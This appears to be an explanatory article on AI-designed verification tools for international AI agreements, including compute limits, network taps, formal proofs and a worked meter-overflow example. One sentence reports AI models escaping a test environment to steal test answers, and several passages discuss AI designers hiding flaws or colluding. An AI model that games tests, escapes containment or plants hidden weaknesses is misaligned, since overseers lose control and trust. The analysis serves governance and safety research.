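# AI-designed verification technology for international AI agreements

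## What an AI agreement would need to check

AI-designed verification technology is a proposed set of instruments and procedures, designed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, that states would use to check whether other states are keeping an agreement to limit AI. This checking is called *verification*. The proposal requires that people be able to examine each design and the evidence for it, so that nobody has to trust the AI that made it.

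States seldom accept arms control limits unless they can verify that their rivals have done the same, and better verification methods have sometimes made more treaties possible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible.

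Suppose the only rule in an agreement between two rival states is that each must declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation. The rule allows training of any size as long as it is declared. To rely on the rule, each state needs to know about every large collection of AI computers on the other's territory and what those computers are doing.

### The machines and the rule

Training produces an AI model. A program works through large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when it computes an answer to a person's question.

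AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of training and inference. Researchers often count AI chips in units of one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, their power supply, their cooling and the network that lets thousands of them work on one job. *Compute* means both computing power and the amount of calculation a job takes. Engineers count that amount in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

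Compute is convenient to regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny others access to advanced chips, and the operations can be counted. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. In its March 2026 *Summary* of methods for verifying AI agreements, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. MIRI also points out that most chips that run AI models can train them too. If a state claims to use its chips only for inference, somebody therefore has to verify that.

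Where to set the limit is disputed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and verification schemes. Four of them would forbid training above a ceiling, which ranges a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose the two states agree that a run must be declared at 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If each chip sustains 40 per cent of that rate, 10,000 H100s reach the threshold in about a month.

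### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. The inspecting party has to confirm that the other side uses its declared compute as stated, and that there is no large undeclared use of compute.

An inspected party can cheat with declared compute by lying about the work, for instance by recording a training run as inference, or by describing the work truthfully and hoping that nobody notices it breaks a rule. It can cheat with undeclared compute by running a secret job on chips in a known data centre or by building a secret data centre.

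A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever of these four routes is least likely to get it caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres (the numbers are invented), the system's real detection rate is near 30 per cent, and better checks on declarations would not raise it. This rule of thumb does not account for a state that combines several violations, each too small to notice.

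Detecting hidden sites is probably the weakest part of verification today. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a facility must be to be indistinguishable from an ordinary building, and found that this depends mostly on cooling equipment. The first three columns of the table below come from their analysis, and the last applies the arithmetic above to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Size of site (H100s or equivalent) | Continuous power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
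|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, far too big for the building | About 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | About 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | About 8 years |

The middle row is the difficult case, because a site that looks like a hospital from the air could cross the threshold within a year. The same site would need a month if the threshold were 10²⁴, and most of a century, too long to matter, if it were 10²⁷. Ten such sites could also share a training run. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

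The evidence for 10,000 chips as the limit of reliable detection is thin. It comes from one open-source project, whose satellite image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide those sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that conceals its facilities carefully could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Production records give a second, cruder bound. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a hundred times what the example's training run needs, although those chips are surely not all in one place.

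New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the advanced ones. A state that joined an agreement honestly could easily document its future purchases, but would have more trouble documenting the chips it already owned.

### Both sides have secrets

Neither state would agree to let the other's engineers read everything on its machines, although doing so could in principle settle every question about declared compute. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model, which may have cost billions of dollars to develop. The machines also hold users' private data, and some may be doing military or intelligence work that the state would not show even to an ally. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they examine.

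States guard some information more closely than the rest. Baker and colleagues expect the location of data centres to be easier to share than their contents, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The inspecting party also needs secrecy, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about them. And a developer who has seen the test questions can train a model to pass the test while leaving the dangerous ability in place.

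A verification tool has to satisfy two states that suspect each other. One such tool might be a box that clips onto the cables between AI chips and records the traffic. If the inspecting state builds it, the inspected state will want to know whether it also secretly sends copies of the traffic to the inspecting state. If the inspected state builds it, the inspecting state will want to know whether it has been rigged to hide violations. A reputation for good engineering doesn't resolve either concern, so both states need to examine the design and then the box itself.

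*Confidential computing*, a set of features in some recent commercial chips, already provides part of the answer. It lets several parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks the method is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on today's versions if the United States or China tried hard to break them. He also sees an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see. Both sides can read all of the program's code and confirm that it stores and sends only what the job requires.

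### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the available verification methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers the whole task, including both declared and undeclared compute, so a state can use several layers and still verify compliance if one fails.

1. Security features in AI chips. Functions built into the chip record what it has run and support *attestation*, a signed statement by the chip about its identity, software or state. No other layer gives so close a view, but one side may distrust the chip's makers, and owners may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.
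2. Network taps. Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and a secure computer compares the traffic with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware around the chip.
3. Analog sensors. Meters record physical quantities such as power use, from which analysts estimate how much computing took place. Trusted machines repeat samples of the declared work (*recomputation*) to see whether the declarations are true and add up to the total.
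4. Whistleblower programmes. Employees who learn of a violation get a protected way to report it and a reason to do so. States could start these at once, but their value depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are.
5. Interviews. Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. The method has precedents and needs little technology, and it fails against people who lie well.
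6. National intelligence. Each state uses its own human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations. This needs nobody's consent, but other countries can hardly confirm what an agency says it has found.

The layers are "largely independent," according to the paper, and that seems mostly right. Bribing an engineer, for example, would not break a power meter. But the second and third layers both send their data to small, jointly secured computer clusters for analysis. If both used the same cluster design, one flaw in it could undermine both layers.

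### How ready the tools are

The last three layers depend more on people and laws than on new technology. The first three need hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three until research has made substantial progress. The open problems they list include confirming from network traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner claims, building enclosures that nobody can open unnoticed, and comparing a finished chip with its design.

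Harack and colleagues similarly judge that rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today but could be verified after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, which makes the estimate more credible. It is still expert judgement rather than an engineering schedule, and they make it conditional on political will. Much of the wait comes from the AI chips, which take years to redesign and years more to replace. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy.

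MIRI distinguishes present from future measures in much the same way. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Chips that report their own location or activity need better protection first, because a well-equipped attacker can extract the secret key from a present-day chip and use it to fake the reports.

In the most systematic survey, from April 2026, Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms from the literature as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. On-site inspection, coarse monitoring of electricity use and export controls were graded as deployable now. Counters on the chip that measure its computing, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, were graded as in need of research and development, a class for which no working prototype exists. These are also among the tools that a treaty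 between rivals would need most. Ansari relied on published work and leaned towards caution where sources disagreed, so the grades could miss progress inside companies.

Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in late 2026, that point would come between 2032 and 2034. Ansari worries about the delay because states can impose rules on chip hardware only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that concentration may not last.

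Some engineers have started building verification technology. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes both its successes and its failures. This is the developers' account of their own work, and the pilot is much smaller than the thousands of chips an agreement would cover.

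### Why the question became pressing in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the count later rose above 1,300. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

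They want the US government to support joint work among countries on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they do not name a specific device or treaty. Their reason is that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society might then need more time, and it currently has no way to get it.

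The letter's timing was partly due to an accident. Nolan reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The letter was also a response to competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each player does better by racing ahead whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both hold back. A company or country can escape only if it can make its own restraint depend on the other's, which requires being able to see whether the other is holding back.

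Signatories differ on how they would use such tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their statements. One OpenAI researcher thinks survival requires a coordinated slowdown, while a colleague signed with the remark that he is not in favour of stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI, who did not write as a signatory, complained that the letter plays down the danger and doubted that security measures or oversight would hold once AI systems improve themselves. If he is right, the tools need to be used early, and one that arrives in 2034 may be too late.

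Much of what is missing is engineering, such as a tap that copies traffic without leaking anything, a protocol that catches false declarations, and a seal that shows tampering. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into its own software. Such systems might shorten the years needed to design and develop these tools. They might also make mistakes that no one notices or deliberately build in a weakness, and a state has little reason to accept an instrument designed by a rival's AI without checking it. The question is whether AI could supply the missing designs in a form that people on both sides can check for themselves.

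## Why ask an AI for a design instead of a plan

Suppose the two governments ask a very capable AI system how to keep AI development at a safe pace. It could return a plan covering which limits to propose first, what to concede in return and when to bring in the chip manufacturers. The plan might be excellent, but its success would depend on how a parliament, a rival's generals and several dozen companies reacted. Officials can't test the plan beforehand, so adopting it would mean trusting the AI.

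They could instead ask the AI to design a network tap that cannot send anything back into the data centre. It would produce a circuit diagram, a parts list and a test procedure. Engineers from both sides could build the tap and try to break it, so it would matter much less where the diagram came from.

The argument for asking an AI for designs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who approve a plan they cannot evaluate are trusting whoever made it.
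2. People can check some outputs without trusting their source.
3. Tools for verifying AI agreements are, or could be, outputs of this kind.
4. So a very capable AI could strengthen the governance of AI without anyone having to trust it to govern.

Premise 1 is nearly a truism and simple arithmetic establishes premise 2, so most of the disagreement is about premise 3. The conclusion also assumes that better tools would help states agree. Harack and colleagues expect research to help by reducing costs and security concerns, but they also see political barriers that research would not remove.

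### Finding an answer and checking it

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would fail 168 times before reaching 1,009, but confirming the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes only one multiplication.

The larger a number is, the harder it is to factor compared with checking proposed factors. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, and internet security depends on that difference. The multiplication gives the same result whether the factors came from an expert, a liar or a lucky guess. Cook applies this to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less when answers are far easier to check than to generate.

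Something similar holds for mathematical proofs, since a reader can follow many proofs that she could never have found. Her check is only as good as her attention, though. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, and Kempe had not been trying to fool anybody. (Formal proofs, in which a small program confirms every step, are meant to remove this weakness.)

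*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalizes and proves the common belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements already proposed.

Some claims are much harder to check than a pair of factors. The number 1,022,117 also has no prime factor below 1,000, but no single example can show this. A doubter has to divide it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000 or ask for an argument that covers every case.

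A demonstration can show that a verification tool works in a particular case, for example that a tap records the traffic of a training run. But two suspicious states care most that the tap never leaks a secret and that no training run could evade it. A demonstration can't establish either, because both are claims about every case.

### What a monitoring scheme has in common with a device

A device is usually easier to check than a strategy. It has a fixed, exact specification, engineers can repeat tests on it, rivals can examine it themselves, and whether it works depends little on how people react to it. These advantages hold for a device on a laboratory bench, but they weaken once it is part of a monitoring scheme and the inspected party has studied the design and is looking for a way around it.

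A device can meet its specification and still fail to catch cheating. For example, a specification might require a power meter to raise an alarm whenever a rack of chips draws more than 30 kilowatts for over an hour, on the theory that training draws heavy, steady power. (These figures are made up.) Even if the meter works perfectly, an inspected party that has read the specification can run its secret training at 29 kilowatts or pause it every 50 minutes. The scheme fails because the specification describes what training usually looks like, and a cheater can make it look different. A specification is harder to evade if it refers to something cheaters cannot easily do without, such as the large volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together, but somebody still has to argue that cheaters cannot do without it.

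Repeated tests have a similar limit. Ten thousand trials give a good estimate of how often a part fails by chance, but an adversary will look for an input or temperature the testers never tried. Paying skilled people to attack the device is more informative, but their failure is evidence only about what those attackers could do with that budget in that year.

Rival states can examine a design effectively between them, but each has an incentive to report only the flaws that would hurt it. The inspected state's engineers will object at once if they discover that the tap leaks information, but they have every reason to keep quiet about a blind spot and use it later. The inspecting state has the opposite incentives. Only one side is sure to report each kind of flaw, so both states need engineers good enough to find the flaws their rival would hide. A state with few chip designers could not rely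 on its rival's.

The whole scheme also depends on people much more than the tap does. Guards have to admit inspectors, analysts have to read the alarms, and governments have to take an alarm seriously when the other side calls it a malfunction. An inspected party could trigger false alarms on purpose until everyone ignores them. The scheme is therefore partly a strategy, and officials will find it about as hard to evaluate as other strategies.

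So premise 3 is much more plausible for components than for whole schemes. An AI could design a tap, a tamper-evident seal or a protocol for comparing records, each with a narrow specification that engineers can test. People would have to judge separately whether these parts together would catch a determined cheater, based on attack exercises and experience.

### Whether checkable outputs can be powerful

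Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, would reject premise 3 for any tool that human engineers couldn't design themselves. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most fields, will kill everyone. He thinks survival requires a "pivotal act", a single very large task that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world.

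Yudkowsky thinks people could not have an AGI propose such an act and reliably check the proposal before carrying it out. He argues that the AGI considers options people would never think of, and that its output takes effect in a world nobody fully understands. If people could not have devised the act themselves, it must rely on facts they do not know, so they cannot trace its consequences. An AI whose actions they could fully trace would be weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that an AGI cannot produce any output that people could check first and then use to save the world.

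He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study a correct drawing and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they had not discovered.

They could still build it and feel the cold air, but they could not rule out side effects, such as the coolant being poisonous. Similarly, a network tap might leak information through a physical effect that its examiners do not know about. States could reduce this danger by refusing any design that relies on unfamiliar principles, but familiar parts can also behave in unexpected ways.

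Yudkowsky makes an exception for things that people can already do without AI, and verification tools may nearly qualify. Harack and colleagues and Ansari both estimate that developing them would take human engineers several years. If those estimates are roughly right, an AI designer would mainly save time, and its designs need not contain anything a good engineer couldn't learn.

The pivotal act would be the restraint of the states that use the tap, not the tap itself. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would hold off AI that far exceeds human ability until developers can build it safely. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

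This would probably not persuade Yudkowsky. He writes that the problem is hard because other developers do not want to be stopped, and that restraint by all the large actors only gains time unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops everywhere. These are doubts about whether a treaty could succeed, not about whether people can check a tap. His argument about checking is strong against designs that surpass human engineering, but fairly weak against designs that human engineers would have reached a few years later.

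### Christiano's reply and Wentworth's objection

Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), answered in 2022 that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks checking is much easier than generating in almost every area of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Testing whether an AI chip is good is also much easier than building a good one, at least for someone who can run experiments on the chip. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of evaluating a chip's design and manufacturing process, though he has less first-hand experience of that.

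When a sceptic asked about builders who set out to deceive, Christiano agreed that somebody could make hardware that only looks useful. He expected this to be harder than making useful hardware, and expected people to recognise a good argument that exposed the deception.

His hardware example only partly supports the use of AI-designed tools. People discover that a chip is useless when they try to use it, but a tap that leaks only when it receives a particular signal works perfectly the rest of the time. Experiments can therefore reliably show that a tap does its job, but not that it does nothing else.

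John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the rule only seems true because people look at convenient examples. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, where "verification" means checking an answer, he starts from NP, roughly the class of computing problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking a solution is probably easier than finding one within NP, but that doesn't show checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems where checking is easy.

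His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, since it can just print a word, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop.

One reader replied that a customer who asks for a program that stops, and receives one she can't follow, can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. This seems right, and states could do the same. Suppose they require a tap that can't inject traffic into the data centre. A tap that runs a million lines of software might meet the requirement, but nobody could be confident that it does. The states could reject that design and ask for one that splits the light in an optical fibre and passes a copy to a detector, with no light source on the detector's side. An engineer could take this tap apart and see that it has no means of transmitting.

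Rejecting designs that are hard to understand may mean losing the ones that catch the most cheating. It also does not fully protect against an opponent who searches for cases that will fool the customer's own judgement. According to another comment under Wentworth's post, it is easier to write secure software than to verify that somebody else's is secure. The defender has to look everywhere for a single flaw that an attacker can put all his effort into hiding.

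The optimists' best answer is that people can easily confirm a flaw once someone shows it to them. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. The same reader who proposed sending bad programs back says laypeople can recognise the tricks in some entries fairly quickly after an explanation. Similarly, Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that when a second AI model points to a suspicious line of code, judging whether it is a bug is much easier than finding it himself would have been.

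AI systems and rival engineers could search the design for flaws while people judge only the flaws they report. If they report none, the design may be sound, or they may have missed something. Fixing every confirmed flaw also does not show that no others remain. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that he and Christiano see AI differently because they disagree about how easy checking is. He says that if he changed his mind on this point, most of his other conclusions would change accordingly.

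For verification tools, how much this matters depends on whether states are more worried about missed violations or leaked secrets. A commenter who defends delegation notes that catching fraud only requires a meaningful chance of detection. The same is true of catching violations, since a tap that exposed half of all secret training runs might deter most of them. Protecting secrets is harder, because even a single leak of a model's weights cannot be undone. A few undetected blind spots in an AI-designed tool may therefore be tolerable, but one undetected leak may not be. States would need much stronger evidence that the tool doesn't leak, which is also where ordinary testing helps least.

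### Separating the proposer from the approver

Two proposals describe how to organise the work so that the AI that produces a design has no say in accepting it.

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes an alternative to the common picture of a powerful AI as a single agent that forms and carries out its own plans. His "open agency" divides the work into separate roles. AI models produce many different proposals on request, most of which are discarded. Other, independent models criticise the proposals and help people choose one. Different systems then carry out the chosen proposal in small steps, with a budget and a deadline. Very capable models could fill any of these roles. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

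For a network tap, each state could have some of its own AI systems propose designs and others look for faults in the rival state's proposals. Engineers from both states would choose among the designs that held up, and factories under joint supervision would build the chosen one. Some of Drexler's readers objected that such an arrangement would be too slow to defend against a hostile AI, but that hardly matters for a tap, which states can take months to choose. The proposers and critics might also collude, as Yudkowsky has argued sufficiently intelligent systems would. This is part of the wider problem of designers that deceive.

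David Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), relies more on mathematics and less on critics. The idea works roughly as follows:

1. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and understand it as well as they understand existing science. The model covers a range of possibilities wherever the facts are uncertain.
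2. People state in the model's language which outcomes are unacceptable.
3. An AI searches for a course of action that avoids those outcomes across the whole range of possibilities.
4. A separate program, itself proved correct, checks this. The AI can make the check faster or slower, but it cannot make a wrong answer pass.
5. Representatives of the people affected review the result and decide whether to use it.

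Dalrymple meant this for planet-scale problems, where even the first step of building the model is enormously ambitious. He called the hope of training a sufficiently accurate model that people fully understand more speculative than what existing systems had achieved. Verification tools are among the easier applications of the idea. A tap, for example, needs only a model of some circuits, a cable and a communication protocol, and engineers already have much of that model.

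The model still has to include whatever an attacker might do, such as heating the box or measuring its power supply. According to a comment on the proposal, an AI searching for a design that passes will also tend to exploit any weakness in the specification. If the specification forbids the tap from transmitting over its network port but doesn't mention radio signals, a design that leaks by radio would pass. The AI wouldn't need bad intentions, because the search keeps any design that passes.

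Somebody therefore has to read the specification very carefully. Dalrymple concedes that people are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He is somewhat reassured by the example of Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code.

Dalrymple has since called the 2022 draft largely outdated. The idea grew into Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funding agency ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that paying teams to train specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. The programme turned to tools that any capable AI could use to produce software and hardware designs that come with proofs. A proof has to cover all cases, so it is harder to game than a set of tests.

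In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann describes a division of labour that suits verification tools well. AI does the hard searching, the checker stays small, and people focus on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She adds that a proof has value only if its recipients are willing to rely on it. A state that did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the actual device. Ammann reports that early international agreement on the original scheme, in which powerful AI would operate only behind a mathematical gatekeeper, has become less likely. A tap requires less of governments than that scheme did, but it would face some of the same reluctance.

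### The decision that remains

Even a perfect tap only reveals violations. If it showed that 3,000 chips had spent a week on an undeclared job, governments would still have to decide whether this was a breach or a clerical error, whether to demand a visit, and whether to stay in the agreement. An analysis in War on the Rocks proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. A jointly run secretariat would compare reports of chip use with inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The analysis also warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint", which the parties must already have.

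States make some of these decisions in the specification, before the tool exists. When they set the amount of computation that triggers an alarm and the acceptable rate of false alarms, they are deciding which activities to tolerate and how often they are willing to accuse each other. An AI can draft the specification and point out cases it fails to cover. But if officials approve the draft without understanding what it permits, they are again trusting whoever made it, as in premise 1.

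## Checking a design by mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those that testers never try. It therefore suits claims such as "this tap never transmits" or "this meter never lets through more work than the agreement allows". Engineers call proving such claims about software and hardware *formal verification*. In this term, "verification" means checking a design rather than checking whether a state complies with an agreement.

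When an AI is the designer, the work has five steps:

1. People write the specification in a formal language, meaning one exact enough for a computer to process.
2. Engineers or the AI describe the design in the same language: what the device stores, what inputs it accepts and how each input changes what it stores.
3. The AI searches for a proof that any device fitting this description always meets the specification.
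4. A *proof checker*, which is a small program, goes through the proof line by line. It accepts a line only if that line follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules.
5. People read the specification and the description and decide whether they match the device they want and the conditions it will work in.

Step 3 is the hardest. Tegmark and Omohundro point out in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. They expect AI to help partly by splitting proofs into pieces. If each symbol were a choice between two options, a proof of 40 symbols would have about a trillion candidates, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols would have about two million in total.

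Step 4 is easy by comparison. The time it takes is proportional to the length of the proof, and the checker for Metamath, an established proof system, is 300 lines of code.

The checker rejects invalid proofs no matter how many are submitted, so nobody has to trust a proof's author, just as nobody has to trust the person who supplies the factors of a number. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write both the program and the proof, but never the checker. A dishonest author's best remaining option is to submit a valid proof of the wrong statement, which step 5 is meant to catch.

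### A meter for compute

Suppose an agreement gives a data centre a fixed allowance of compute, and a small meter has to approve each job before the chips run it. The meter stores two numbers: *limit*, the allowance, and *used*, the compute it has approved so far. When a job of cost *c* arrives, the meter admits it only if

used + c ≤ limit

and then adds *c* to *used*. Otherwise it refuses the job and changes nothing. Costs are never negative. The specification is that the total cost of the admitted jobs never exceeds the limit.

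A proof by induction shows that a claim is true at the start and that no single step can make it false. The claim here is that *used* equals the total cost of the admitted jobs and is no greater than *limit*.

- At the start the meter has admitted nothing, so *used* and the total are both 0, which is no greater than the limit.
- Suppose the claim is true when a job arrives. If the meter refuses the job, nothing changes and the claim is still true. If the meter admits it, then used + c ≤ limit. That sum becomes the new value of *used*, so *used* is still within the limit. The total has also risen by *c*, so it still equals *used*.

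Since no job can make the claim false, it holds after any number of jobs, whatever their sizes and order. The proof does not depend on predicting what the inspected party will submit.

Suppose an engineer builds the meter with an 8-bit counter, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. When a sum passes 255, the counter starts again from 0. The limit is 250 units, the data centre has used 240, and a job that needs 20 more arrives. The sum should be 260, but the counter shows 260 − 256 = 4. Because 4 is less than 250, the meter admits the job and records that the data centre has used only 4 units. The inspected party can repeat this as often as it likes.

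The repair is to change the test to

c ≤ limit − used

which compares 20 with 10, so the meter refuses the job. This version needs its own proof that nothing wraps around. *Used* is never greater than *limit*, so the subtraction cannot go below zero. Any job that passes the test leaves *used* at or below *limit*, which is at most 255, so the addition cannot overflow either.

| | Whole numbers, as in the proof | 8-bit counter | 8-bit counter, repaired |
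|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 260 ≤ 250 | 4 ≤ 250 | 20 ≤ 10 |
| Decision | Refuse | Admit | Refuse |
| *Used* afterwards | 240 | 4 | 240 |
| Total cost of admitted jobs | 240 | 260 | 240 |

The first proof was correct for whole numbers, which never wrap around, but the engineer used 8-bit arithmetic. If step 2 had described that arithmetic, no proof would have existed, and the search for one could have found the job of cost 20 as a counterexample.

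Real counters are larger, but they also have to hold larger numbers. A 64-bit counter goes up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak rate performs that many operations in about 13 hours, and a limit of 10²⁵ operations would not fit in the counter. The meter would need at least 84 bits, or it would have to count in units larger than one operation.

### The specification gap

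The faulty meter also satisfies the reasonable-sounding specification "*used* never exceeds *limit*". The 8-bit meter stores a number only after it passes the test, so the stored value never exceeds 250. An AI could deliver this design with a valid proof that it meets the specification, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. To rule out this fault, the specification has to refer to the total amount used by all admitted jobs, which the faulty meter does not store.

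The *specification gap* is the difference between what a formal statement requires and what people meant by it. Another example is the tap that leaks by radio but still meets its specification, which mentions only the network port. A deceptive designer could aim for such a gap.

The description of the design can also contain assumptions that are easy to overlook. The repaired meter is safe only while the limit stays fixed. If the two states agree to lower it from 250 to 200 when the meter has already counted 240, limit − used is −40, which an 8-bit counter shows as 216, so the meter will admit another 216 units of work. The description also assumes that jobs arrive one at a time. If two 10-unit jobs arrive together at 240 and the meter tests both before adding either, it admits both and the total reaches 260. A reader who knows how data centres work might well notice that the description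 leaves out simultaneous jobs, but the proof checker only checks the proof against the description.

None of these proofs shows that *c* reflects the work actually done. The meter takes *c* as a number supplied with the job. If the inspected party declares a *c* of 20 for a job that should have a *c* of 2,000, it breaks the agreement even though the meter behaves exactly as proved. Someone therefore has to measure the work, either on the chip or by repeating some of it.

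### What people still have to trust

The *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for a guarantee to hold. For the meter, it includes the proof checker and its logical rules, the specification, and the description of the design. It also includes the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the chip that runs them, and the seal that keeps people out of the box.

Two hostile states would find the proof checker easier to accept than the compiler or the chip. A checker of a few hundred lines is short enough for each state to write its own, run it on its own computer and insist that both checkers accept the proof. A false proof would then pass only if it exploited a flaw in each checker. Compilers are much longer, but researchers have proved a realistic one correct. The chip is a harder problem, because the chip installed in the device may differ from its design.

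People still have to judge the specification and its assumptions. Ammann proposes that AI help these reviewers by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the meter, such a tool might show them what happens when the limit changes.

### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply proof to far more than a meter. In a paper they call a manifesto, they argue that people can control AGI only by running it on infrastructure that provably obeys human rules. Two of their ideas would matter for an agreement on AI.

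In *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. *Provably compliant hardware* is physical equipment that provably meets a formal specification. One example is an AI chip that will not run a program without a proof that the program obeys certain rules. If an agreement banned undeclared training, the chip could in principle also require proof that a program follows the agreement's rules.

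The work would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them, partly because controlling the chips could limit how fast frontier AI advances. People would write the specifications with AI's help, and AI would do most of the rest.

Their main argument for insisting on proof uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find.

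This is partly right. For the meter, either a proof exists or some sequence of jobs breaks the limit, and a motivated enough adversary will look for that sequence. But the theorem does not guarantee that the proof is short enough for anyone to find. It also applies only to the device as described, so it does not cover attacks outside that description, such as heating the chip until a stored bit flips.

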